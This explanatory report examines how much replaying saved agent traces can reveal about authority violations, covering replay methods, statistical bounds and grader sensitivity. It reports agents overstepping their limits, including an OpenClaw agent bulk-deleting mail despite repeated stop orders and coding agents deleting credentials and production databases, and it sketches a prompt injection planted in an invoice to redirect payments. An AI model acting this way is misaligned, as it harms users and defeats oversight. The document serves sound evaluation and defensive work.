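# How much a fixed replay corpus can show about authority violations outside it

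## Replayed traces and authority violations

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a mail client, a command line or a payment service, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Developers commonly test agents by replaying saved records of past runs whenever the model or the software around it changes. They check how the agent behaves, including whether it stays within what its user or the company that deploys it has allowed. Replay covers only the saved runs, and an agent in daily use keeps meeting situations that none of them contain.

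Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran into that gap in February 2026 while running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Then she pointed it at her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting mail in bulk anyway. In the screenshot Yue posted, she asks at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, then tells it to stop three times in the next three minutes, while commands to clear out old mail keep appearing. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

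Yue attributed this to compaction. Everything the agent reads, including emails, goes into the model's context window, which holds a limited amount of text. When the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents and loses some of the detail, which Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* likens to JPEG compression. The test inbox was small, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the instruction to wait was lost in the process.

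She did not present this as the whole explanation. In a follow-up post reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something and had not figured that part out. Compaction alone also does not explain why three new orders to stop had no effect.

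If Yue was right about the main cause, more weeks on the test inbox would not have helped, because the runs there were presumably all too short to fill the context window and trigger the fault. She was watching live runs and had no formal test set. A developer who had saved those weeks of runs and replayed them before every update would also have missed the fault, but would have had a more reassuring test score.

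### Traces, corpora and authority

A trace is the record of one agent run. It contains the instructions, the messages, the tool calls (the model's requests to other software, such as a request to delete a message), the results of those calls, and the final answer. Usage varies, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. A replay corpus is a fixed set of traces that a developer runs again, in whole or in part, to test an agent or its safeguards. In *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) describe a replayable test system that a team at the video-editing company Descript built from real user projects. After each change of model, the system measures quality, cost and errors in under six hours.

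Fixed replay corpora often serve as regression tests, which check whether an agent still handles the tasks it used to handle. Anthropic advises that such tests should pass at close to 100%. A clean pass is therefore the normal result, and it mostly shows that an update has not broken anything the team already tests for.

A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether a trace contains a violation, and its verdict depends on which evidence it checks. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight, but the booking counts only if the database holds a reservation.

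Authority means what the user or operator has permitted the agent to do in a given task. The operator is the business that deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions. OpenAI uses the word a little differently in the rules for its own models, where every instruction has an authority level that determines which one prevails when the company, a developer and a user disagree. Such a ranking helps much less when nobody has given a relevant instruction, and most people never list what is off limits.

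*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and one was a backup holding the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five. The software allowed this, and the user had asked for a tidy-up, but no sensible reading of the request covers deleting the credentials. In less clear cases, a grader's label is partly a judgement about what the user meant. When Qu and colleagues had 50 runs from their benchmark labelled again, agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

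An authority violation is an action that the agent takes or attempts outside its authority, whether or not it causes harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also leaves harm out of its definition. Yue had withheld permission, and the agent still lacked it even if compaction had removed her instruction from the text the model was working with.

### Choice, execution and harm

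A model can issue an unauthorised tool call that the surrounding software never carries out, and a call that is carried out may not cause anyone a loss. Stories about agent failures tend to treat the call, its execution and the loss as one event. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both calls ran, whether or not they did any damage. In a third example, Anthropic says only that an agent attempted to migrate a production database.

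Qu and colleagues cite two cases of obvious damage. In 2025, an agent from the company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS and the backup on the same volume. An agent can also cause harm while staying within its authority, for example by paying a forged invoice that a user told it to pay.

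Published accounts of the Yue incident differ in just this way. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes it as attempting to delete emails. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes a message the agent generated afterwards, which said it had trashed and archived "hundreds" of emails without approval. "Hundreds" is the most specific of these descriptions, but it comes from an apology the model generated on request. The same message says that the agent remembered the instruction, which is hard to reconcile with compaction having removed it, unless Yue's question had just supplied it again. The state of the mailbox would be better evidence than any of these accounts.

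A test's result depends on whether it counts attempted violations or only completed ones. Qu and colleagues call an operation overeager when it falls outside the actions that a prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises and also either changes the state of the system or reads from a listed sensitive location. Intentions that are not carried out do not count. Suppose a developer adds a permission check, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call, and it refuses every unauthorised deletion. Overeager deletions fall to zero on Qu and colleagues' measure, even though the model still issues them as before. A count that includes attempts would not change. Replaying the same traces with the check on and then off would show the difference between the two counts, and a developer who reports "no violations" should state which count was zero.

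### Where the traces come from

How much a corpus can show also depends on how it was built. Anthropic used a version of each of the three usual methods when it tested a permission check for Claude Code. The check uses a second model to judge the riskier actions and block those the user did not authorise.

A random sample of real traffic can show how often something happens. For authority, the quantity of interest is the violation rate, which is the share of runs, over a stated distribution of inputs, that contain at least one authority violation. Anthropic's nearest equivalent was a set of 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, which it used to measure how often the check blocks harmless actions. The rate was 0.4%. That figure applies to other users only as far as their sessions resemble those of Anthropic's employees, who may well ask for different things than an accountant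 would.

Collected failures can show only whether a known fault still occurs or whether a safeguard now catches it. Anthropic had 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, and the check let through 17% of them, or about nine. Anthropic's guide to evaluation recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures and turning users' complaints into tests. This is a sensible way to prevent repeats, but such a set can't show how often failures occur, because every case is in it for having gone wrong. It also omits failures nobody noticed. Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic writes that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, so a collection that relies on refusals probably misses many failures.

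Written scenarios can cover situations that have not come up yet. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data where it should not go, many of them disguised, and the check missed 5.7%. But a set like this tests the agent's conduct only in situations the writers thought of, and the writers' wording can greatly affect the results. Qu and colleagues made pairs of scenarios that were identical to the byte except for one block of text setting out the scope of the user's consent. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. Across the models they compared, removing the block raised the rate by between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points. The 0.0% result therefore measured whether the agent could follow an explicitly stated boundary.

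If Anthropic had used only the synthetic set, it would have estimated its check's miss rate at about a third of the rate found on the real cases. The comparison is loose, since one set concerns leaked data and the other concerns many kinds of overreach, but it is still a good reason to ask where a corpus came from before interpreting its score. Pooling the sources does not help, because a single pass rate over sampled traffic, old failures and invented scenarios depends on how many of each the developer included, and so does not estimate any rate that would occur in use.

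### A mail and payments agent

In an invented example, a company offers small businesses an agent that reads incoming mail, answers routine messages and pays invoices. Its standing instructions let it pay suppliers on the customer's approved list, up to a limit the customer sets. It must ask before paying a new payee, sending money to a changed bank account or exceeding the limit. It may archive mail but may not delete any unless told to. The developer replays its full corpus of 3,000 traces before releasing a new version. The grader looks for any attempted or completed action outside those permissions and finds none.

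Even if the 3,000 traces are a random sample of the past few months' runs and the grader made no mistakes, the developer has learned only about those 3,000 recorded situations. The developer wants to know about other runs, and the clean pass might support two quite different claims about those.

One kind of generalization is to ordinary inputs the agent has not seen, such as next month's invoices from people who mean no harm. Most will look much like the corpus, but a few will differ, as when a customer signs up with twenty years of mail or a supplier changes banks halfway through a thread. Yue's real inbox was an ordinary input in this sense. Results on old traffic may carry over to new traffic because nobody is choosing the inputs to exploit the agent's weaknesses, but this depends on how rare violations are and how much the traffic changes.

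The other claim is about inputs that an attacker chooses. Someone trying to steal from the company can send an invoice with text telling the agent that the supplier has a new account and the owner has already approved it. This is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic lists it as a cause of dangerous actions separate from overeagerness and honest mistakes. An attacker with access to a copy of the agent can test many wordings and send only one that works. Even a violation rate of zero on ordinary invoices would put no limit on how often that message succeeds.

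## What a replay re-runs and what it holds fixed

The developer of the mail and payments agent replayed 3,000 traces. "Replayed" can mean at least four different tests, and in two of them the new model never runs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) calls the word overloaded because some tools send recorded inputs to a live model, while others reconstruct an old run from its stored outputs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) asks anyone reporting a replay to state which conditions it held fixed.

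| Kind of replay | What runs again | What comes from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Playback of model outputs | The agent's own code | Every model response, and usually every tool result |
| Re-checking of tool calls | The permission check or the grader | The whole run |
| Resampling from a prefix | The model, for one response | Everything before that response |
| Continuation with simulated tools | The model and the agent's code, to the end of the run | The start of the run, and examples for the simulator to draw on |

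### Playback of recorded model outputs

During recording, a program sits between the agent and the model provider and saves each request with its response. During playback, the agent's code runs again, and the program returns the saved response to each request. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes such a system, which keeps the responses in a file called a cassette and makes no calls to the provider during playback.

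Playback is a good test of the code around the model. If a developer rewrites the part that reads the model's tool calls, and the new version loses account numbers before they reach the payment service, playback will expose the bug. It shows nothing about a new model, because the new model produces none of the outputs. If the developer of the mail agent upgraded the model and played back all 3,000 traces, the old model's responses would come back, as free of violations as before. The score would be the same even if the new model paid every invoice twice. Some software guards against this mistake. The *deterministic replay* feature of Bernstein, a program for running agents, aborts by default if the prompt, the order of the tool results or the model's name differs from the recording.

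The open-source tool agrepl extends playback to everything the agent exchanges with the outside world. According to *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026), running an agent again does not reproduce an earlier run because the model samples its words at random, outside services change their data, and the network and the machine add noise. agrepl intercepts all of the agent's outside traffic and saves it as a trace. On replay, it derives a key from each request, looks up the saved response and blocks all outbound connections. The agrepl README calls replay "a lookup, not a re-execution", which is true of the responses, but the agent's own code does run again.

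Mudasiru proves a determinism property for this scheme and reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays of five workloads. The property guarantees that the same program sending the same requests gets the same answers every time, so a developer looking for a bug can reproduce a failure on demand. It does not make the agent deterministic. A fresh run of the same model on the same invoice can still go differently, and the reported replays cover only five workloads. Faithful replay also does not make the recorded behaviour acceptable, because a trace containing an unauthorised payment replays perfectly too.

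The agrepl web page, *Debug AI agents with deterministic replay*, suggests that developers fix code and tweak prompts offline. Replay works well for fixing the code that handles a response. But a tweaked prompt is a new request, so replay either finds no matching saved response or, if the matching is loose, returns the response to the old prompt. Neither outcome shows how the model would respond to the new wording.

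A playback system can also hold too little fixed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric served every model response from the recording in all ten test scenarios, but it had no substitute for tool results, so the tool calls went to the live environment. Only two of ten tool-using workloads completed. For a payments agent, failing to complete would be safer, since a completed replay might pay the old invoices again.

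### Re-checking of recorded tool calls

In this kind of replay, a program reads the tool calls from a trace and applies a set of rules to each one, without running any part of the agent. Assay's *Replay Engine* checks arguments, the order of calls and lists of forbidden tools, and processes a trace of 1,000 calls in about 30 milliseconds. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a permission check that first translates each proposed action into a standard form, so that requests to "deploy" and to "release" a service become the same action. The check logs the standard form, and a developer can later apply a changed policy to the logged actions without running the agent.

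Re-checking tests the permission check or the grader. If the developer of the mail agent wants to lower a payment limit from $5,000 to $1,000, re-checking will show within seconds which past payments the new limit would have stopped, including the legitimate ones. The check may need more than the trace, though. In Faramesh, a decision can depend on the state of the system, such as how much the agent has already spent, so a fair re-check needs that total as it stood at the time.

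Re-checking also cannot show what would have happened after a refusal. In the recorded run, the payment went through and the agent continued. If the payment had been refused, the agent might have asked the owner, given up, or split the invoice into several payments below the limit, but the trace contains none of those continuations. Assay's documentation recommends live runs for comparing models.

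### Resampling from a prefix

In this kind of replay, the developer picks a point in a trace, rebuilds what the model saw at that point and asks the model under test for one new response. Suppose the old model noticed that a supplier's bank details had changed and stopped to ask the owner. The developer can cut the trace just before that question and see whether the new model asks or pays. The grader can judge the proposed tool call, so no tool has to carry it out.

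The rebuilt state has to be exact. In *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), it includes the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history. One run from that state is not enough, because hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. A model that makes a payment without asking one time in twenty will pass a single-run test 95% of the time. Shah attributes the variation to rounding errors and to providers processing requests in batches of different sizes, and adds that some current models may not accept a temperature setting.

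Even many draws test the model only in a situation that another model created. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes two assumptions behind such tests for agents that operate phone screens. One is that the agent would have followed the recorded path up to this point. The other is that a history written by a different agent, without the tested model's own reasoning, is a fair substitute for its own. The paper proposes inserting the model's own reasoning into the history whenever its action exactly matches the recorded one. This makes the history more realistic but still assumes that the agent would have followed the recorded path. A new model that never opens the thread about the bank change will never reach the decision that the developer tested.

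Scoring a response by whether it matches the recorded action can also rank a worse agent above a better one, as *GUI-Libra* (2026) shows with a small calculation. Suppose a step has one recorded action, one equally valid alternative and one wrong action. An agent that picks them 20%, 70% and 10% of the time is right 90% of the time but scores only 0.2 for matching. An agent that picks them 40%, 10% and 50% of the time scores 0.4, though it is wrong half the time. A test of authority should therefore compare the new action with what the user permitted rather than with the recorded action.

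### Continuation with simulated tools

A full continuation lets the model carry on to the end of the task. Each new tool call needs a response, and for a payments agent the real bank cannot provide it, so a simulator does. *StableToolBench* (2024) returned a stored response if it had one. If it didn't and the real service was unavailable, a model generated a response. *Firefly* (2026) is stricter. If a call is identical to a recorded one, the simulator returns the recorded output. If the call differs in a small detail, a model writes a response based on similar recorded calls, and if its meaning is different, the agent gets an error. In *Firefly*, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were byte-for-byte copies of real outputs.

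Recording more calls in advance reduces exact-match misses but may not eliminate them. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, found them unavoidable even after extensive recording, because agents write the same request in slightly different ways. It stores the responses invented for these misses separately, so the main store contains only real ones. OpenAI has also built a tool simulator and scored its realism.

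Of the four kinds of replay, this one tests the most, since the model and the agent's code have to work together over many steps. It doesn't test the real tools, and a fault in the simulator can look like a fault in the agent. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked 14 simulated tools for the workplace app Lark against 50 real traces, after reconstructing the state the system was in before each trace. Otherwise a simulated tool could fail because it had no record of a user who existed in the real system. A simulated bank would likewise need the right balance and the right list of approved suppliers.

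Firefly's rule for unfamiliar calls is sensible in general, but it causes a problem in tests of authority because an unauthorised call is often one that no earlier agent made. For example, an agent that attempts an unauthorised payment may receive an error and stop. This violation is counted only if the test counts attempts as well as completed calls. Even then, the replay cannot show what the agent would have done next if the payment had gone through.

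Continuations also make it harder to find the cause of a violation. Shah points out that resampling an early step also resamples every later step, so an early step that had no influence can appear to have changed the outcome.

### How a run leaves the recorded path

A recording contains results only for calls the old agent made. If the old agent searched the mailbox for a supplier's name and the new one searches for an invoice number, the recording has no result for the new search. Khatchadourian's protocol therefore requires an explicit rule for calls that match nothing in the recording.

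Even a small chance of departing from the recording at each step makes a departure likely over a long run. Suppose the new agent has a 98% chance of making the recorded call at each step, given that it has done so at every earlier step. The chance that it matches the recording for all 50 steps of a run is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If all 3,000 traces had 50 steps, about 1,910 runs would depart from the recording. With a 95% chance per step, fewer than 8% of runs would match throughout. For 95% of runs to match throughout, the chance per step would have to be about 99.9%.

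Departures appear to be common even when the model has not changed. In *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each attempted 100 invented finance cases three times. Among the cases with complete records, 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's repeats and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's gave the most common decision for their case. For the full sequence of tool calls, with arguments and results, the shares were only 51.5% and 45.0%. The lowest possible share with three repeats is 33%, so the tool-call shares are closer to complete disagreement than they look.

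Some of these departures are trivial, such as a differently worded reason for passing a case to a human. Others change what information the agent gets. In one case, three Sonnet runs looked up past fixes under slightly different labels. One run got nothing back, while the other two got a record of 50 earlier cases. All three reached the same decision, so comparing only their final answers would not have revealed the difference.

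The steady 98% is a simplification, because departures tend to come early. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 tasks repeatedly on six models, all now old, and collected 1,140 traces. About 60% of first divergences fell within the first two steps. The models were fairly consistent in their choice and order of tools, with a mean similarity of 0.87, but less so in the arguments they supplied, at 0.69. The arguments matter a great deal for payments because they include the payee and the amount.

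How a test treats departures from the old trace can decide its result. If every call in that trace was authorised, a run that repeats exactly those calls under the same permissions cannot contain a violation, so any new violation must be a departure. A test that stops at the first unmatched call and discards the run as invalid therefore keeps only runs that were bound to pass. A reckless model would have fewer runs left, but none of them would contain a violation. The developer of the mail agent should report how many of the 3,000 runs departed, grade the departing call, and state where any later tool results came from.

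### Replay of recommendation logs

Throwing out the mismatches is sound in one well-known case. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, wanted to test ways of choosing the lead story on Yahoo!'s front page without trying each one on live visitors. Their log recorded some details about each visitor, which article Yahoo! displayed and whether the visitor clicked, but not what the visitor would have done with a different article.

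The method goes through the log one visit at a time and runs the new algorithm to see which article it would have shown. It keeps the visit only if that article matches the logged one, and records whether the visitor clicked. The share of kept visits with a click is the estimate of the new algorithm's click rate.

Replay works here because Yahoo! chose the logged articles at random. With K articles to choose from, the logged article has a 1/K chance of matching the algorithm's choice on each visit, whoever the visitor is and whatever the algorithm prefers. The matching visits, which replay keeps, are therefore a fair sample of all visits. If editors had shown sports stories mainly to sports fans, an algorithm that recommended sports to everyone would have matched mostly on visits from fans, and its estimate would have been too high.

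The method needs a lot of data. With K articles available, keeping T visits takes K times T logged ones on average, so the team's log of about 40 million events, with about 20 articles available at any moment, would yield roughly two million matches. The estimates came close to the click rates that Yahoo! measured live, both for single articles and for whole days. This comparison tested the method under conditions that broke some of the assumptions behind the proof. For example, articles came and went, and visitors returned.

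The method relies on uniformly random choices, which an agent's traces lack. The mail agent did not choose its payees at random, and Li and colleagues doubt that uniformly random choices are practical where mistakes have serious consequences. A language model does sample its outputs, so its log has some randomness, and the method can be adapted to choices that are random but not uniform. But if the old model almost never paid an unapproved account, the log has almost no examples of what follows such a payment, and reweighting cannot supply them. Longer runs are also harder to match. A visit to the front page involves one choice, whereas a run with 50 random choices between two equally likely options would match a given recording about once in 10<sup>15</sup> tries.

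### Replay of driving logs

Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem when they test a planner, the software that decides where the car goes, on recorded traffic. In an open-loop test, the planner sees a recorded scene and proposes a path, but the path doesn't affect what it sees next, much as in resampling from a prefix. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the plan and the planner has to respond to the resulting situation, which is similar to a continuation with simulated tools. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that an open-loop test scores the planner in situations an expert driver's decisions led to, while a closed-loop test uses situations that the planner's own decisions led to.

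A closed-loop test may still use recorded traffic. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the test car gets new views of the road as it moves, but the other vehicles follow their recorded tracks and do not react to it, even if it brakes in front of them where the original driver did not. Recorded emails have the same problem. If the new mail agent asks a supplier to confirm a changed account, the supplier's next recorded email is still a reply to what the old agent wrote.

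*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same planners. A traditional open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, was nearly useless for predicting the closed-loop driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, although the seven pairs of scores it lists give about −0.14. With so few planners, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The planner with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score.

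A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, did much better. It replays the surrounding traffic for four seconds and scores the plan for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90 across eight planners, though some ranked differently on the two. SafeDrive, for example, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where it drove cautiously and was penalized for being too slow. The collision part of the NAVSIM score had a correlation of only 0.45, but this is weak evidence against it because the eight planners' collision scores differed little (97.8 to 99.5) and the closed-loop score also rewards finishing the route.

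Unresponsive traffic may not be the main reason for the remaining gap. In *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, replacing replayed vehicles with reacting ones in the closed-loop test had little effect on the correlation. How the simulator carries out a plan can matter more. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared planners before and after training to improve their scores. Some of the gains turned into losses when the simulator steered a modelled car along the planned path instead of moving it exactly as planned.

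A rank correlation of 0.90 would help a developer choose between versions of a planner, and replay may similarly help them choose between two versions of the mail agent. But a ranking does not give a violation rate. All eight planners could crash ten times as often in closed loop as in open loop and still rank in the same order.

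## What zero violations in a sample implies about the violation rate

To learn how often the mail agent oversteps, the developer has to count violations in a proper sample of runs, and even a count of zero doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the 3,000 traces are independent random draws from the runs the developer cares about, the new model ran each one to the end, and the grader makes no mistakes, then finding no violations puts an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the violation rate. Real tests rarely meet all of these conditions, and the usual shortfalls either raise the bound or remove it.

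### The bound for a clean pass

If the violation rate is p, a single run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The upper bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to a small number α, which the developer chooses in advance. Setting (1 − p)^n = α and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has had the side effect being studied. Their example is the cancer drug cisplatin, which can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the formula gives an upper bound of 28% on the rate of hearing loss at 90% confidence, only slightly below 31%.

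For the mail agent, n is 3,000. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05, so the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.0998%. An agent with that rate would commit about 1,000 violations in a million runs.

At 95% confidence, the bound is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

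The 95% confidence level means that if the true violation rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no violations. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, a claim that requires a prior belief about the rate, as in Bayesian methods. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, which could be far lower or even zero. A single violation in the 3,000 traces would have raised the bound only modestly, from about 0.1% to about 0.16%.

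| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Chance that 3,000 runs are all clean at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 97% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 29,957,322 | 99.97% |

An agent that violates its authority once in 10,000 runs would pass the developer's test about three times in four. At 10,000 runs a day, it would commit about one violation every day. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take a corpus a thousand times larger. Claims about rates well below 1/n need a further assumption about how violations arise.

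A clean pass is also weaker evidence about rare violations than about common ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing how likely a clean result is at a suspected rate and at half that rate. For a suspected rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean pass over 3,000 traces is about 4.5 times as likely if the true rate is half that, which is decent evidence for the lower rate. For a suspected rate of 1 in 10,000, it is only 1.16 times as likely.

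Comparing two versions of an agent takes even more prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a test needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, the same calculation gives about 37,000. If the old and new mail agents both pass all 3,000 traces, the developer can't tell whether the new one violates its authority half or twice as often as the old one.

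### Traces that resemble one another

Few developers have 3,000 unrelated situations to test. Suppose the mail agent's developer wrote 150 templates, such as an invoice from a known supplier or a request to change bank details, and made 20 traces from each by varying the names and amounts. If the agent handles one of the 20 properly, it will probably handle the other 19 the same way, so they add less evidence than new situations would. Real traffic can have the same problem if a few customers send most of the mail.

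Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of traces per template and ρ is the intraclass correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters, which here are templates. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, so the 3,000 traces carry about as much information as 448 independent ones. Putting 448 into the formula raises the bound to 0.67%, or about 1 in 150.

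Kaur calls this substitution a heuristic because the design effect corrects for variance, not for the chance of seeing no events. The paper recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own violation probability and these probabilities follow a smooth curve. For the mail agent, that model gives a bound of about 0.35%, but the bound depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody has observed. If a few templates violate in about 30% of runs and the rest never do, the correlation is still 0.3 but the bound is about 0.60%. The heuristic figure of 0.67% is therefore a reasonable cautious choice. In the worst case, where all 20 traces from a template always have the same outcome, only the 150 templates count and the bound is 2.0%.

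A developer can't estimate the correlation between traces from a corpus with no violations, because every trace has the same outcome. The clustered standard error that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposes for ordinary test scores is exactly zero for such a corpus. The developer has to take a value for the correlation from other data, such as traces from an earlier version of the agent that did commit violations. A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which made the 2,400 answers equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

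### Repeated runs of one prefix

Resampling makes it easy to reach 30,000 runs, but each additional run of the same prefix adds less information. Suppose the corpus has 150 prefixes, and runs from the same prefix have a correlation of 0.3. Running each prefix 20 times gives as much information as 448 independent runs. Running each 200 times, for 30,000 runs in all, raises that figure only to 494, and no number of repeats can raise it past 150/0.3, or 500. Adding 50 new prefixes with 20 runs each would raise it from 448 to 597, with 1,000 extra runs instead of 27,000. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting such repeats as independent.

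Repeated runs from the same prefix show how reliably an agent behaves at that one decision. If the mail agent asks the owner in all 20 runs of a prefix where a supplier's bank details have changed, its chance of paying without asking at that point could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to below 1% takes 299 runs without a violation, all of which test the same email thread.

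Repeating a test is most useful when outcomes vary from run to run. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, at several temperatures and random seeds. A grader classified each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the most common verdict for that request 92.5% of the time. These percentages may not apply to today's agents, because the requests were single messages to far weaker models and the grader caused some of the variation.

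Kim and Lee (2026), in *BTS-AgentBench*, ran larger models three times per task as agents that answer questions about sensor data. On 41 tasks about district heating, the GPT model they tested passed 27 all three times and failed the other 14 all three times, so the second and third runs added nothing. Claude Opus was less consistent on the same tasks, and 16 of its 94 passes came on tasks where another run failed or went unscored. How much a repeat run adds therefore depends on the model, and a developer who runs each trace once can't tell how consistent their model is.

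A report should also state whether it counts prompts or runs. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, at 95% confidence. The share of harmful responses is closer to what a user would experience, but it cannot be calculated because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

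### Violations the grader misses

So far, the bound covers only violations that the grader would detect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation, in which the reported rate equals the true rate times the grader's sensitivity (the share of real violations it catches), plus any false alarms. False alarms can only raise the reported rate, so dividing the bound by the sensitivity gives a safe bound on the true rate. If the mail agent's grader catches 70% of violations, the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.14%. If the traces are also clustered, it rises from 0.67% to 0.95%, nearly ten times the developer's original figure.

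The 70% is an estimate too. Suppose the developer planted ten violations and the grader caught seven. At 95% confidence, the true sensitivity could be as low as 39%, and dividing by that raises the upper bound on the violation rate to 0.25%, even for independent traces. The two 5% risks of error also add up, so the guaranteed confidence in the result is only 90%. Planting more violations takes little work and narrows this uncertainty. It also shows whether the grader can flag violations at all, since a grader that never did would also return 3,000 clean verdicts.

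Sensitivity can be very low when a grader checks only a task's outcome. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check traces against them. The paper applies it to customer-service runs from a benchmark that awards full marks when the final database and the agent's final message are correct. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with full marks, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. Many of these breaches were trivial, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Others were close to authority violations. Another model, o4-mini, changed customers' accounts without the required identity check in seven instances.

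Sharma and colleagues selected the runs to balance successes and failures, so the 83% is not a violation rate for real use. AgentPex also makes mistakes. Human annotators agreed with all 13 of the AgentPex flags they checked, but they looked at only two runs that it had passed, far too few to show how many violations it misses.

Kim and Lee's benchmark checks an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, so it can measure how many failures a final-answer check misses. An agent might, for example, query the wrong sensor and still produce a plausible report. Of 216 runs that failed at least one requirement, 123 passed the final-answer check. The check flagged the other 93 (43%), but it found every failed requirement in only 14. If the mail agent's grader also caught only 43% of violations, the bound on the violation rate for independent traces would be about 0.23%. Some of the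 benchmark's requirements may be stricter than a person would want, though. Two reviewers read 31 failed runs, and both judged 30 of them semantically valid.

Reading the whole trace helps, but some harm leaves no sign there. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) give the example of an agent that emails a slide deck to the group its user named. The trace looks routine, but the group's membership list contains an outside address. They compared two graders on 127 confirmed harms. One read the trace and caught 60%, while the other inspected the files and records the agent had changed and caught 78%. Together, the two caught 86%. A single grader given both kinds of evidence caught fewer than the pair, partly because it looked less carefully at the changed files. For the mail agent, a grader of the second kind could inspect the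 payment ledger and the mailbox after each run.

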